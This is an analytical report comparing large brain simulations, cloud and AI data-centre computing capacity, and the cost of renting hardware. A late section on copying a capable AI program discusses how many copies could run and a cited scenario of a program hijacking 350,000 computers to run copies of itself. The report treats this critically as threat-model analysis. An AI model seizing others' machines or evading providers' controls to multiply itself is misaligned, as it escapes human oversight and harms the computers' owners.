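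The simulation was probably slow because of the lookup in step 3 of NEST's procedure. The network fired about 8.4 billion spikes per biological second, and every core had to check every spike against its table, although more than 99 per cent had no target there. Dividing 2,482 seconds by 8.4 billion gives 0.3 microseconds per spike, or about 600 clock ticks. That is plausible for a lookup in a 600-megabyte table, which is far too big for the processor's fast cache. Sending the lists should have taken much less time, perhaps half a minute at the full speed of a network link.

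This reconstruction uses published averages, and profiling the running program might show a different division of time. It agrees with the paper's explanation that most operations in such simulations are random memory accesses for delivering spikes. Kunkel and colleagues warned that FLOP/s is therefore of limited relevance for measuring these programs.

So the slowdown factor of 2,480 is a poor measure of how much computation a brain needs. Much of the slowdown came from the method used to distribute spikes, and better software could reduce it without new hardware. The run also shows that a machine's HPL speed is a poor predictor of how fast it can simulate a brain. K reached Kurzweil's 10^16 operations per second in 2011 but still needed 41 minutes to simulate one second of activity in a network with 2 per cent of a brain's neurons.

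### Larger networks with simpler wiring

IBM held the previous record. Its 2009 simulation had 1.62 billion neurons with about 5,700 synapses each. OIST said K's simulation had 6 per cent more neurons and 16 per cent more synapses. IBM had needed less than 0.144 petabytes of memory, about a seventh of what NEST used. It wired its network in modules, so the program could exploit the regular pattern and use only 16 bytes per synapse. NEST, by contrast, could handle any wiring, and anyone could download it. Helias and colleagues complained that IBM had not released its simulator or described it fully enough for others to reproduce it.

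IBM later simulated a much larger network with Compass, a program that models the design of its brain-inspired TrueNorth chip. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a preprint on a platform for whole-brain simulation, Compass reached 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses on an IBM Blue Gene/Q supercomputer. That is three-quarters of the neurons in a human brain, but only about 250 synapses per neuron. With neurons averaging 8.1 spikes per second, the simulation ran 388 times slower than real time. Compass processed about 3.3 × 10^11 synaptic events per second of computer time, 16 times as many as NEST on K. The chip's layout is fixed and regular, which makes it much easier to spread across processors than a random network.

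K later ran a model with 68 billion neurons. *Digital Twin Brain* reports that researchers used all 82,944 available processors to simulate a human-sized cerebellum with a 2019 program called MONET. The cerebellum has about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons but only about 85 synapses per neuron, and its circuitry repeats in flat layers. MONET divided the layers into tiles, one for each processor. At that ratio of synapses to neurons, the model would have had about 5.8 trillion synapses, roughly half as many as the NEST network, although it had 37 times as many neurons.

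In 2019, the Japanese supercomputer Shoubu simulated a cerebellum the size of a cat's, with a billion neurons, in real time.

Neuron counts are a bad way to rank brain simulations. Synapse counts are better, since synapses take up most of the memory and the spikes crossing them account for most of the computation. But synapse counts don't show whether the wiring resembles a brain's.

### Diesmann's prediction about exascale computers

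When RIKEN announced the K result, Diesmann said that if petascale computers could represent 1 per cent of a human brain's network, then simulating the whole network, down to each neuron and synapse, "will be possible with exa-scale computers hopefully available within the next decade". OIST reported that researchers in Japan hoped to have such computers by 2019.

The hardware arrived with Frontier in 2022, within the decade Diesmann had forecast. The simulation did not come as quickly, and whether it has been done yet depends on what counts as the whole brain.

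Two projects have reached 86 billion neurons. The earlier one, from Fudan University in Shanghai, had 47.8 trillion synapses and ran on 14,012 graphics processors, according to Feng and colleagues. That synapse count is half of the lowest usual estimate for the whole brain, and averages about 560 per neuron. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the program does not store individual synapses. It therefore can't adjust each synapse based on that synapse's history.

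The Fudan team combines simulation with data assimilation, a technique that weather forecasters also use. The program adjusts the model's parameters to bring its output closer to recorded data. This ties the model to a real brain more closely than random wiring does, but matching the data used to adjust it is weaker evidence than correctly predicting new data.

CerebroSim has twice as many synapses, and its designers addressed the problem that seems to have slowed NEST on K. Its messages averaged 357 bytes, while a network link needs packets of several kilobytes to work efficiently. CerebroSim therefore bundles spikes heading in the same direction and sends them only to the processors that need them. It also uses the brain's signal delays, so a spike that is not due for several milliseconds can travel while the processors do other work. This raised performance by 59 to 262 per cent compared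 with sending every spike to every processor.

CerebroSim can also run without storing synapses. When a neuron fires, the program feeds the neuron's number and a few other values into a random number generator, which produces the same targets, strengths and delays every time. In a test on part of the brain model, this method and a more compact index cut memory use to 22 per cent of the original. The method works only if the synapses never change. They don't change in CerebroSim's brain model because Feng and colleagues left out learning, which biologists don't yet understand well enough to set the parameters for a whole brain.

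The full model needed at least 4,608 of LineShine's nodes, about a fifth of the machine. Those nodes have 2.65 petabytes of memory, or 27 bytes per synapse, compared with about 100 on K.

Diesmann's prediction has therefore come true for neurons, but for synapses only at the low end of the estimates. His figure of 1 per cent implied a brain with 10^15 synapses, ten times as many as CerebroSim simulated. At 24 bytes each, as on K, 10^15 synapses that could learn would need 24 petabytes of memory before counting any lists or tables, and LineShine has 13 petabytes. His argument assumed that memory would grow along with speed, but from K to LineShine memory grew far less than speed did.

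He made no promise about how fast the simulation would run. Nobody outside the project can tell how fast CerebroSim ran relative to real time, because Feng and colleagues report that the computation took just under 50 minutes but not how much brain activity it covered. Their speed of 24.44 petaflop/s isn't enough to work this out. At that speed, CerebroSim would run faster than real time if it needed only as many operations as the estimate for NEST and its neurons fired five times per second. The team doesn't claim to have run faster than real time, so the program presumably does much more arithmetic per neuron or per spike.

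### JUPITER

Diesmann's group is now working with JUPITER, the exascale machine at Jülich. It remains one of the world's five fastest supercomputers, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JUPITER Remains Among the Five Fastest Supercomputers*. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported that the team had shown that JUPITER could run a spiking network of 20 billion neurons, the scale of the human cortex.

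The paper supports a weaker claim. Golosio and colleagues estimate that their method could reach 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER. Their largest actual simulation, with 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, ran on 1,024 graphics processors of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer whose operators don't allow larger jobs. For larger networks, the team used a dry run, in which four processors build their own shares of a network as if thousands of others were building the rest. This shows how much memory the network would need and how long it would take to build, but not how fast the simulation would run, because no spikes are simulated.

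The extrapolation is still worth taking seriously, because the method stores every synapse individually. Each graphics processor on Leonardo held 2.5 billion synapses, not far below the 3.4 billion per processor in the Fudan model. The Fudan model has far more neurons mainly because each one has a twentieth as many connections.

### Smaller models with more biology

In 2025 a team from the Allen Institute in the United States and several Japanese institutions simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on Fugaku. The model had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The NEST network on K had about 200 times as many neurons, although Fugaku was 42 times as fast as K.

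The mouse model's extra computation went into simulating biophysically detailed neurons, whereas NEST treated each neuron as a single voltage with a threshold. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports that the team based the mouse neurons and their connections across 86 brain regions on the Allen Institute's databases. The simulation used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, so each node handled about 62 neurons, compared with over 22,000 per processor on K.

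Supercomputers also run simulations of more detailed neurons more efficiently. The mouse simulation ran at an estimated 7.31 petaflop/s, or 1.7 per cent of Fugaku's HPL speed. That is low, but hundreds of times the share that NEST appears to have reached on K. The processor has many equations to solve for each neuron between spikes, so it spends less of its time waiting for memory.

A human brain has about 9,500 times as many neurons as the mouse simulation. If the computation grew in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating a human brain at the same pace would take a sustained speed of about 70 exaflop/s, over 30 times what LineShine reaches on HPL. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute called the mouse simulation a "technical milestone" that gave the team confidence in building much larger models. Planned uses include studying how seizures spread and looking for early signs of disease,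 but whether the model can serve them depends on how closely its activity matches that of a real mouse.

Other teams use simple neurons and concentrate on the wiring. A widely used model of the macaque monkey's visual cortex covers 32 areas, each represented by a one-square-millimetre patch, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses in total. On 32 graphics processors, Golosio and colleagues ran it about 15 times slower than real time. They checked that its spikes had the same statistics as in an earlier version of their program, which tests the software but not the model's biological accuracy.

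A single desktop graphics processor can run the same model. NVIDIA's *Researchers Demo ‘Almost-Unlimited Size’ Brain Simulations Using GPUs* describes how a team at the University of Sussex did this by regenerating connections whenever a neuron fired, as CerebroSim would later do. The simulation took 35 per cent less time than an earlier run on a supercomputer. Better software helped more here than a larger machine, but the method again rules out simulating synapses that learn.

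A comparable model of one hemisphere of the human cortex has 3.5 million neurons and 42 billion synapses, according to EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level*. It is about 500 times smaller than the random network on K.

### Neuromorphic machines

Purpose-built hardware can also speed up simulations. Neuromorphic computers are designed around networks of spiking neurons, usually with many small processing units that each have their own memory close by. This reduces the data transfers to and from main memory that slow ordinary supercomputers.

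A standard test for brain simulations is the cortical microcircuit, a model of the tissue under about a square millimetre of the cortex's surface, with roughly 100,000 neurons and up to a billion synapses. Neuromorphic hardware has run it in real time, and a system called neuroAIx has run it 20 times faster, according to work cited in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026).

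Speed like this is essential for studying learning, which takes hours or years. At the speed K ran NEST, simulating one minute of brain activity would take 41 hours, and simulating one day would take almost seven years. At 20 times faster than real time, simulating a day takes 72 minutes.

A human brain, however, has nearly a million times as many neurons as the microcircuit. Connecting a million such circuits brings back the problem of sending spikes over long distances, because about half of each neuron's inputs come from outside its own neighbourhood. Results on the microcircuit therefore don't show that a neuromorphic machine could run a whole brain in real time.

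The table compares the main simulations. A blank means that the accounts cited here give no figure.

| Simulation | Hardware | Neurons | Synapses | Detail | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2009 | IBM supercomputer | 1.62 billion | about 9 trillion | Modular wiring | |
| Compass | Blue Gene/Q | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Model of a chip | 388 |
| NEST, 2014 paper | K | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | Simple neurons, random wiring, learning | 2,480 |
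| Human-scale cerebellum | K | 68 billion | about 5.8 trillion (estimate) | Layered, repeating wiring | |
| Fudan | 14,012 graphics processors | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Synapses not stored individually | |
| NEST GPU, 2025 | Leonardo | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | Simple neurons, random wiring | |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | Detailed neurons, wiring from data | |
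| CerebroSim, 2026 | LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Simple neurons, wiring partly from scans, no learning | |
| Macaque visual cortex | 32 graphics processors | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | Simple neurons, wiring from data | 15 |
| Cortical microcircuit | neuroAIx | about 100,000 | up to 1 billion | Simple neurons | 0.05 |

### What is missing besides speed

Even with a fast enough computer and enough memory, simulating a human brain would require its wiring diagram, which nobody has. In 2013 OIST described the Human Connectome Project, an effort to map the brain's pathways, as moving fast towards its goal. *BrainCog* (2022), which describes another simulator, noted that there was still no human map showing the direction of connections. Its model of 246 brain areas, at one-hundredth of human scale, assumes that every link between areas runs both ways.

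CerebroSim has far more synapses than existing data can specify. Its designers divided the brain into 19,968 blocks, or voxels. They used one type of MRI scan to estimate the number of neurons in each voxel and another to estimate how strongly the voxels are connected. A table of connections between all pairs of voxels has at most about 400 million entries, while the model has 100 trillion synapses, so there is at most about one measured value for every 250,000 synapses. The average cortical voxel contains almost 900,000 neurons, and the scans can't show which of them connect to each other, so the program assigns those connections at random, following general rules about the layers of the cortex.

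The properties of the cells are just as uncertain. In the K run, all the neurons had the same settings, but real neurons come in many types. CerebroSim draws the strength and delay of each synapse from a bell curve, but what a circuit does may depend on the particular strengths that years of learning have produced. A randomly generated network can have the right number of synapses and average strength without containing anything a person has learned.

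It is also hard to tell whether a simulation is right. A realistic firing rate is a very weak test, because the random network on K passed it. Matching a real brain spike by spike is probably not feasible. In the model of the human hemisphere, the effect of one extra spike spread through the network almost as fast as the signal delays allowed, so even a tiny error in the starting conditions could soon change the activity everywhere. Tests therefore have to be based on patterns of activity or on behaviour.

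CerebroSim's published test compares a normal version of the model with an epileptic one. Feng and colleagues plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons from four voxels and found that the epileptic version fired more irregularly. This is a reasonable first check, but it covers fewer than one in ten million of the neurons and shows only that the two versions differ in a plausible direction. The team also acknowledges an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and the signals in functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. They hope that better models of how neurons affect blood flow will close the gap. The mismatch could also mean that the simulated activity is wrong, and it is hard to tell which explanation is right because no existing technique records individual spikes, wiring and whole-brain activity at the same time.

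A more demanding test would connect a simulated brain to a simulated body, as Kenji Doya of OIST proposed after the K run as a way to study Parkinson's disease. A model that developed a tremor when its creators altered the relevant cells, and lost it under a drug that works in patients, would be far more convincing than one with the right number of neurons. No such result has been reported for any of the whole-brain runs described here.

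Thomas Nowotny, who develops spiking simulators at the University of Sussex, made a similar distinction in Futurism between simulating something the size of a brain and simulating the brain itself. The simple neurons used in the largest simulations may also leave out something essential.

In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* reported on a Stanford University project that will spend five years collecting new recordings and then train a model of the human brain on them. There are already doubts about whether the model will be feasible or useful.

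## How much do cloud services and AI data centres add to available computation?

The largest brain simulations ran on single supercomputers, and forecasters have usually measured available hardware by the fastest single machine. Most of the world's processors are elsewhere, in homes, in cloud data centres that rent out servers by the hour, and in data centres built for AI. A program whose work divides into independent pieces can use nearly all of these processors, but a simulation of a large spiking neural network can use hardly any of them unless they are in the same building and connected by a very fast network.

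### When separate machines act as one computer

Suppose that n machines share a job that proceeds in steps, and that they have to exchange results after each step. The time per step is roughly

t = w/(ns) + l + d/b

where w is the number of operations in the step, s is the speed of one machine, l is the latency (the delay before a message arrives), d is the amount of data each machine has to send or receive, and b is the bandwidth of its connection. Adding machines shrinks only the first term. Once that term is smaller than the other two, more machines barely help.

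Folding@home, which uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move, keeps the first term large. Its scientists break a long simulation into many short ones that start from different shapes of the protein, then combine the results statistically. A home computer might download 10 megabytes, work for ten hours and send back its results. At 100 megabits per second, the download takes under a second, so the computer spends less than 0.01 per cent of its time communicating.

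The spiking network that ran on K in 2014 would be harder to run on the same computers. Its 1.07 petabytes of data would fit in the memory of about 67,000 home computers with 16 gigabytes each, but the machines would have to exchange spikes every 1.5 milliseconds of simulated time, or 667 times per simulated second. If each exchange over the internet took 30 milliseconds, latency alone would add 20 seconds per simulated second. The network also fired about 8.4 billion spikes per simulated second, which is 34 gigabytes at 4 bytes per spike. Receiving all of them at 100 megabits per second would take a computer 45 minutes, slightly longer than K took for the whole computation. A program that sent spikes only to the machines that use them could cut this to about four minutes.

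Computers dropping out would also stop the brain simulation. If each owner switched off their computer once a day, one of the 67,000 would drop out every 1.3 seconds on average, and the others couldn't continue without its neurons. By contrast, when a Folding@home volunteer leaves, the project sends the unfinished piece to someone else.

Machines in one data centre have much shorter delays and more reliable power, but failures still matter for programs that need all the machines to work in step. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate, a million chips would suffer one about every three minutes. Operators regularly save the state of the run and restart from the last copy after a failure.

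### From Amazon's cluster to Microsoft's Eagle

Four systems show what companies and volunteers have managed to combine.

| Date | System | Speed | Basis of the figure | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | Amazon EC2 cluster | 0.24 petaflop/s | HPL | Ethernet in one data centre |
| November 2013 | Cycle Computing's run on Amazon | 1.21 petaflop/s | Theoretical peak | Internet, eight regions |
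| April 2020 | Folding@home | 1.0 to 2.4 exaflop/s | Estimate from the hardware taking part | Home internet |
| November 2026 | Microsoft's Eagle | 561.2 petaflop/s | HPL | InfiniBand in one cluster |

Amazon's cluster ranked 42nd on the November 2011 TOP500, the list on which K first passed 10 petaflop/s. It had 1,064 servers, with 17,024 cores in all, and anyone could rent a server of the same type for $2.40 an hour. The cluster reached a respectable 68 per cent of its theoretical peak over ordinary 10-gigabit Ethernet. The benchmark, HPL, made this much easier because it does so much arithmetic on each block of numbers that a mediocre network can keep up. K was 44 times as fast and reached 93 per cent of its peak.

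Cycle Computing, an American company that managed large jobs on rented servers, assembled 156,314 cores in 2013 for a chemist at the University of Southern California. The 18-hour run evaluated 205,000 compounds for possible use in solar cells and cost about $33,000. Amazon supplied spare servers at a discount and could take them back at short notice. Interruptions did little harm because no compound's result depended on another's. The quoted speed of 1.21 petaflop/s is a theoretical peak (Rpeak). The servers were on five continents, so messages between them could take a tenth of a second or more, and the HPL benchmark would have run at a tiny fraction of that speed. The figure is a fair measure of the capacity available for this job, but it overstates what the same machines could have done as one computer.

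Folding@home became much faster in early 2020, when people volunteered their computers for coronavirus research. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) had reported 290,000 active clients and a speed in the range of 10^15 FLOP/s. In April 2020 the project announced 2.4 exaflop/s. Its scientists later published a more conservative peak of 1.01 exaflop/s, based on about 280,000 graphics processors and 4.8 million processor cores. The two figures can differ so much because the scientists had to assume a typical speed for hardware they hadn't tested. Even the lower figure was several times the HPL speed of Summit, then the fastest supercomputer, although molecular simulations mostly use lower precision than HPL. Folding@home's speed fell again as volunteers lost interest.

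Eagle is the clearest case of cloud hardware working as one computer. Its 14,400 H100 chips sit in the same type of server that Microsoft rents to customers, and it uses an InfiniBand network, as many supercomputers do. TOP500 lists it at 561.2 petaflop/s. It was third when it entered the list in November 2023 and was still seventh three years later, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). Eagle has 26 per cent of the HPL speed of the current leader, LineShine, while Amazon's cluster had 2 per cent of the leader's speed in 2011.

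Cloud companies elsewhere have also entered the TOP500. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) reports that the newcomers to the November 2026 list include a China Telecom cloud platform built with Chinese processors and accelerators.

### What it costs to rent K's speed

An H100 has a peak speed of 67 teraflop/s with 64-bit numbers and about 989 teraflop/s with 16-bit numbers. K's HPL speed of 10.51 petaflop/s therefore equals the combined peak speed of about 157 chips at 64 bits, or 11 at 16 bits. Rental prices vary with the provider, contract length and market conditions, but many offers since 2025 have been between $2 and $4 per chip-hour. At $3 an hour, renting one chip continuously for a year costs about $26,000.

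Comparing the chips' peak speed with K's measured speed favours the chips. Eagle's measured score works out to 39 teraflop/s per chip, which raises the number of chips needed to match K's speed to 270. Matching K's other properties takes far more chips, as the table shows.

| Property of K | H100 chips needed | Cost per year at $3 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| HPL speed, matched by 16-bit peak | 11 | $0.3 million |
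| HPL speed, matched by 64-bit peak | 157 | $4.1 million |
| HPL speed, at Eagle's measured speed per chip | 270 | $7.1 million |
| Memory bandwidth, 5.6 petabytes per second | 1,680 | $44 million |
| Memory capacity, 1.4 petabytes | 17,600 | $460 million |

The last row counts only the fast memory attached to the chips. H100 servers also contain ordinary memory, which is cheaper but slower for the chips to access. Still, repeating the 2014 brain simulation would require renting many more than 160 chips, because memory limited that run far more than arithmetic speed did.

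Renting K's HPL speed would cost only slightly less than K's reported running cost of $10 million a year, but the rent includes the hardware, the building, the electricity and the provider's profit. K's $10 million excludes the cost of building the machine, about $1.2 billion, or around $170 million for each year it was open to researchers. The figure looks low even for running costs. K drew 12.66 megawatts on HPL, and at that rate $10 million would pay for a year's electricity at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, with nothing left for staff or repairs.

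The hourly price of renting one petaflop/s of 64-bit peak computation fell by a factor of 160 from 2011 to 2026, halving about every two years. Amazon's 2011 servers cost about $7,200 an hour per petaflop/s at the normal rate, and Cycle Computing paid about $1,500 in 2013 for discounted servers. In 2026, with an H100 renting for $3 an hour, the price is about $45.

### The fewest new supercomputers on record

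Very little of the world's new computing capacity now appears on the TOP500. Only 27 of the 500 machines on the November 2026 list were new, which TOP500 (2026) calls the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". The list's combined speed rose by about 0.8 exaflop/s in six months, or 4.4 per cent, to 19.57 exaflop/s. HANGANG, a new South Korean machine with 342.6 petaflop/s, accounts for two-fifths of that gain. At this pace, the total would take eight years to double, but one slow half-year is weak evidence of a trend, especially since the list had gained LineShine in June.

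The TOP500's editors attribute the list's slower growth to the AI boom, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). They see no slowing of technical progress, but say that memory and other components have become hard to buy because the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, dominate the market. They also say that growth "has indeed shifted toward AI factories".

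Shortages probably explain part of the fall, but turnover was low before they became severe. The Next Platform counted 45 new machines in November 2025, compared with the 190 or so that were usual until 2012. The AI boom can account for the further drop to 27, but the earlier, larger decline came as owners kept machines for longer. Some buyers may also be waiting for new hardware, since TOP500 says the next change at the top depends on when the next generation of large systems is ready.

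Because submission is voluntary, a count of new entries can't show whether fewer supercomputers were built or fewer were submitted. The Next Platform notes that China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois decline to submit results, even when they run HPL to test a new machine. Operators of AI clusters also have little reason to take one out of service for a benchmark that measures arithmetic their customers rarely use.

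### How much computation AI data centres hold

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates the capacity of large AI data centres from satellite images, building permits and company statements. ITPro reported that the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database in November 2026 held the equivalent of 15.8 million H100 chips.

An H100-equivalent is a unit of 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds up the peak 8-bit speed of the chips at a site and divides by 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second, the peak of one H100. Most AI chips are half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so the conversion is simple:

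1. 15.8 million × 1.979 × 10^15 gives 3.1 × 10^22 8-bit operations per second.
2. Half of that is 1.6 × 10^22 16-bit FLOP/s, or about 16,000 exaflop/s.

This is about 800 times the combined speed of the TOP500, but the comparison is misleading because the TOP500 figure is a measured speed on a 64-bit program, while Epoch's is a theoretical peak for 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The format makes a large difference. Tom's Hardware lists Lux, a new American machine, at 317 petaflop/s with 64-bit numbers and 20 exaflop/s with 8-bit ones, a ratio of 63. For LineShine the ratio is about 15.

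No single conversion factor can correct for this, because the ratio of 64-bit to 8-bit speed varies between chips. Nvidia's GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8 bits, but it has so few 64-bit circuits that it reaches only about 1.3 teraflop/s at 64 bits, a fiftieth of the H100's speed. A site with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would therefore have a 64-bit peak of about 100 exaflop/s if it contained only H100s, but under 1 exaflop/s, less than LineShine's peak, if it contained only GB300s.

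A comparison at equal precision makes more sense. LineShine's 8-bit peak of 40 quintillion operations per second equals about 20,000 H100-equivalents. El Capitan, whose chips are better at low precision, has about 44,000. The largest AI sites have far more than either:

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | 16-bit peak (exaflop/s) | Power for computing (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,460 | 1,246 |
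| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 1,010 | 824 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 810 | 1,037 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 760 | 676 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 760 | 636 |

These are Epoch's estimates from the end of November 2026, when its database had grown to 99 sites. Colossus 2, in Memphis, has about 73 times LineShine's 8-bit peak and 30 times its power supply. Using its cost model, Epoch estimates that a gigawatt of computing power costs $38 billion, so Colossus 2 would be worth about $47 billion. The exascale supercomputers on order in 2024 cost an average of about $400 million each.

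The numbers are approximate. Epoch AI says its estimates of a site's power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time. For most sites, it doesn't know which chips are inside and infers them from what the owner has been buying. Revisions can also be large. Only days earlier, it had listed Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter less.

Epoch estimated in early December that the database included 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. With 15.8 million H100-equivalents in the database, that implies a world total of about 34 million, with a range of 20 to 53 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) had reported a similar figure in January, just over 15 million, but that was for all the AI chips in the world.

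Better coverage of data centres also makes growth in capacity look faster than it is. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, some 15 per cent of the world total at the time. The tracked capacity has since risen more than sixfold, while the world total has probably little more than doubled.

Records at single sites are a better guide, because the largest sites are hard to overlook. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when the leading site had 80,000 H100-equivalents. By comparison, the top HPL speed has been doubling every 23 months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months, so most of the growth in capacity comes from building bigger sites. The rest comes from 8-bit speed per watt, which doubles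 about every 23 months.

Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world's stock of AI chips is expected to grow about tenfold from August 2026 to the end of 2028. Builders have plans on that scale. Epoch AI, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), expects Microsoft's Wisconsin site to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. However, schedules for unfinished sites often slip, and Microsoft paused part of this one in 2025.

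### Training across several sites

One program cannot always use a data centre's full capacity. Epoch notes that owners may divide a data centre among several customers or run many jobs in it at once. But companies can also join sites together to train a single model.

Training an AI model across several sites is much easier than running a spiking network across them. Usually, each site holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples. After each step, the sites average the changes calculated from their examples and apply the average to every copy. A step on a very large model might take ten seconds, while a signal crosses 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about 5 milliseconds, so latency hardly matters.

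Bandwidth does matter. Training a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) produces a trillion changes per step. At 2 bytes per change, each site has 2 terabytes to send. That takes 1.6 seconds over a link of 10 terabits per second, which is tolerable in a ten-second step, particularly if sending can start before the arithmetic ends. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second, it would take almost three minutes, and the chips would be idle most of the time.

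Sites can also reduce traffic by exchanging results less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind tested DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains alone for hundreds of steps before the groups average their results. With 500 steps between exchanges, the model was about as good as one trained in the usual way. For the trillion-parameter example, this would reduce the average traffic to about 3 gigabits per second. The experiment used models of at most 400 million parameters, so it doesn't show how well the method works at the largest scale. In 2024 Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used a similar approach to train a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents, a tiny run by the standards of the leading companies.

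Google has trained models across several data centres since at least 2023, when it described doing so for the largest of its first Gemini models. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* calls this ability a growing focus for the industry and gives Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus as examples. Rankings of single sites understate the size of such clusters. In Epoch's data for June 2026, Google's sites at Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs had between 80,000 and 160,000 H100-equivalents each and about 380,000 together, half of the single-site record at the time.

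### Does cloud access multiply the effect of a working AI program?

Sotala argued that a digital mind could be copied very quickly and that each copy would need only the hardware to run it, whereas a person takes two or three decades to raise and train. The number of such minds would then depend mainly on how much hardware was available. The copies would run independently, like Folding@home's protein simulations, so they could run in different data centres without a fast network between them.

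The argument matters for forecasts that look only at the fastest computer. If a program as capable as a person needed 10^15 16-bit FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought was more likely than not to be enough, one H100 running at full speed could supply it for $3 an hour. Someone with a billion dollars a year could rent about 38,000 chips and run a copy on each. If the program needed 10^17 FLOP/s, the same budget would pay for about 380 copies. These counts are optimistic because AI programs rarely use more than about half of a chip's peak speed.

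The world's AI chips can together perform roughly 3.4 × 10^22 16-bit FLOP/s, enough for at most 34 million copies of a program that needs 10^15 FLOP/s, but only 34 copies of one that needs 10^21. The number of copies of the first successful program that could run in the cloud therefore depends on how much hardware it needs. A program that barely ran on the largest data centre would exist in one or two copies until somebody made it more efficient.

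Peak FLOP/s can also be a poor guide to how many copies of a model a chip can serve. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* ("Total capacity of AI chips grew 4.6-fold in a year", 2026) reports an Epoch index of how many requests a chip can handle at once when AI agents work through long tasks, taking into account memory and the links between chips. By this measure, world capacity rose 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while peak 8-bit speed rose 2.6-fold. The index is a model, and when Epoch checked it on one large language model, the GB300's real output was about half of the prediction. Even so, recent chips seem to have added more capacity for serving copies than their peak speed alone would indicate. Epoch expects a much smaller increase from the next generation.

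Cost is less of an obstacle to running the first thousand copies than the first million. Renting 1,000 chips wouldn't affect the price, but renting a million would take about 3 per cent of the world's stock and push the price up as the buyer outbid other customers. Suppliers can build more, but that takes years and enormous sums. Epoch calculated in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. In an August case study of Anthropic, however, Epoch judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

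Most of the existing chips are also busy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind alone was using the equivalent of 1 to 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI may have used slightly more. A new program could displace this work only if it earned more per chip-hour. A program that could do a skilled person's job for $3 an hour would easily do so, so competing demand limits a very capable program much less than a mediocre one.

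Cloud providers can also restrict a program's access to computation. They limit how many chips a new customer can rent, and they can close an account that breaks their rules. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. With ownership so concentrated, a few decisions could shut a program out of most of the market. But if one of these owners developed such a program, it could deploy it on its own large stock of chips without anyone else's permission.

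Sotala considered a program that broke into other people's computers instead of using the providers. He assumed that it could capture 350,000 machines, the largest network of hijacked computers in one study, that each was 100 times as fast as a typical machine of 2012, and that a mind needed 10^13 FLOP/s. He estimated that this would be enough for 12,000 copies. The figure follows from Folding@home's average of about 3.4 gigaflop/s per client, which multiplied by 100 and by 350,000 gives 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But each machine would supply only 3.4 × 10^11 FLOP/s, so each copy would need about 30 home computers and would run into the same delays that rule out running a spiking network on them.

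More hardware also does not make a single copy think proportionally faster. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, under which n processors speed up a program by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/n), where f is the fraction of the program that can run in parallel. With 99 per cent of the work in parallel, 10,000 processors make the program only 99 times as fast, even if communication takes no time, because the remaining 1 per cent has to run in sequence and accounts for nearly all the running time. Ten thousand copies could read 10,000 papers in the time one copy takes to read one, but they would need about as long as a single copy to work through a proof in which each step depends on the last.

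## How accurate were the forecasts of brain-scale hardware?

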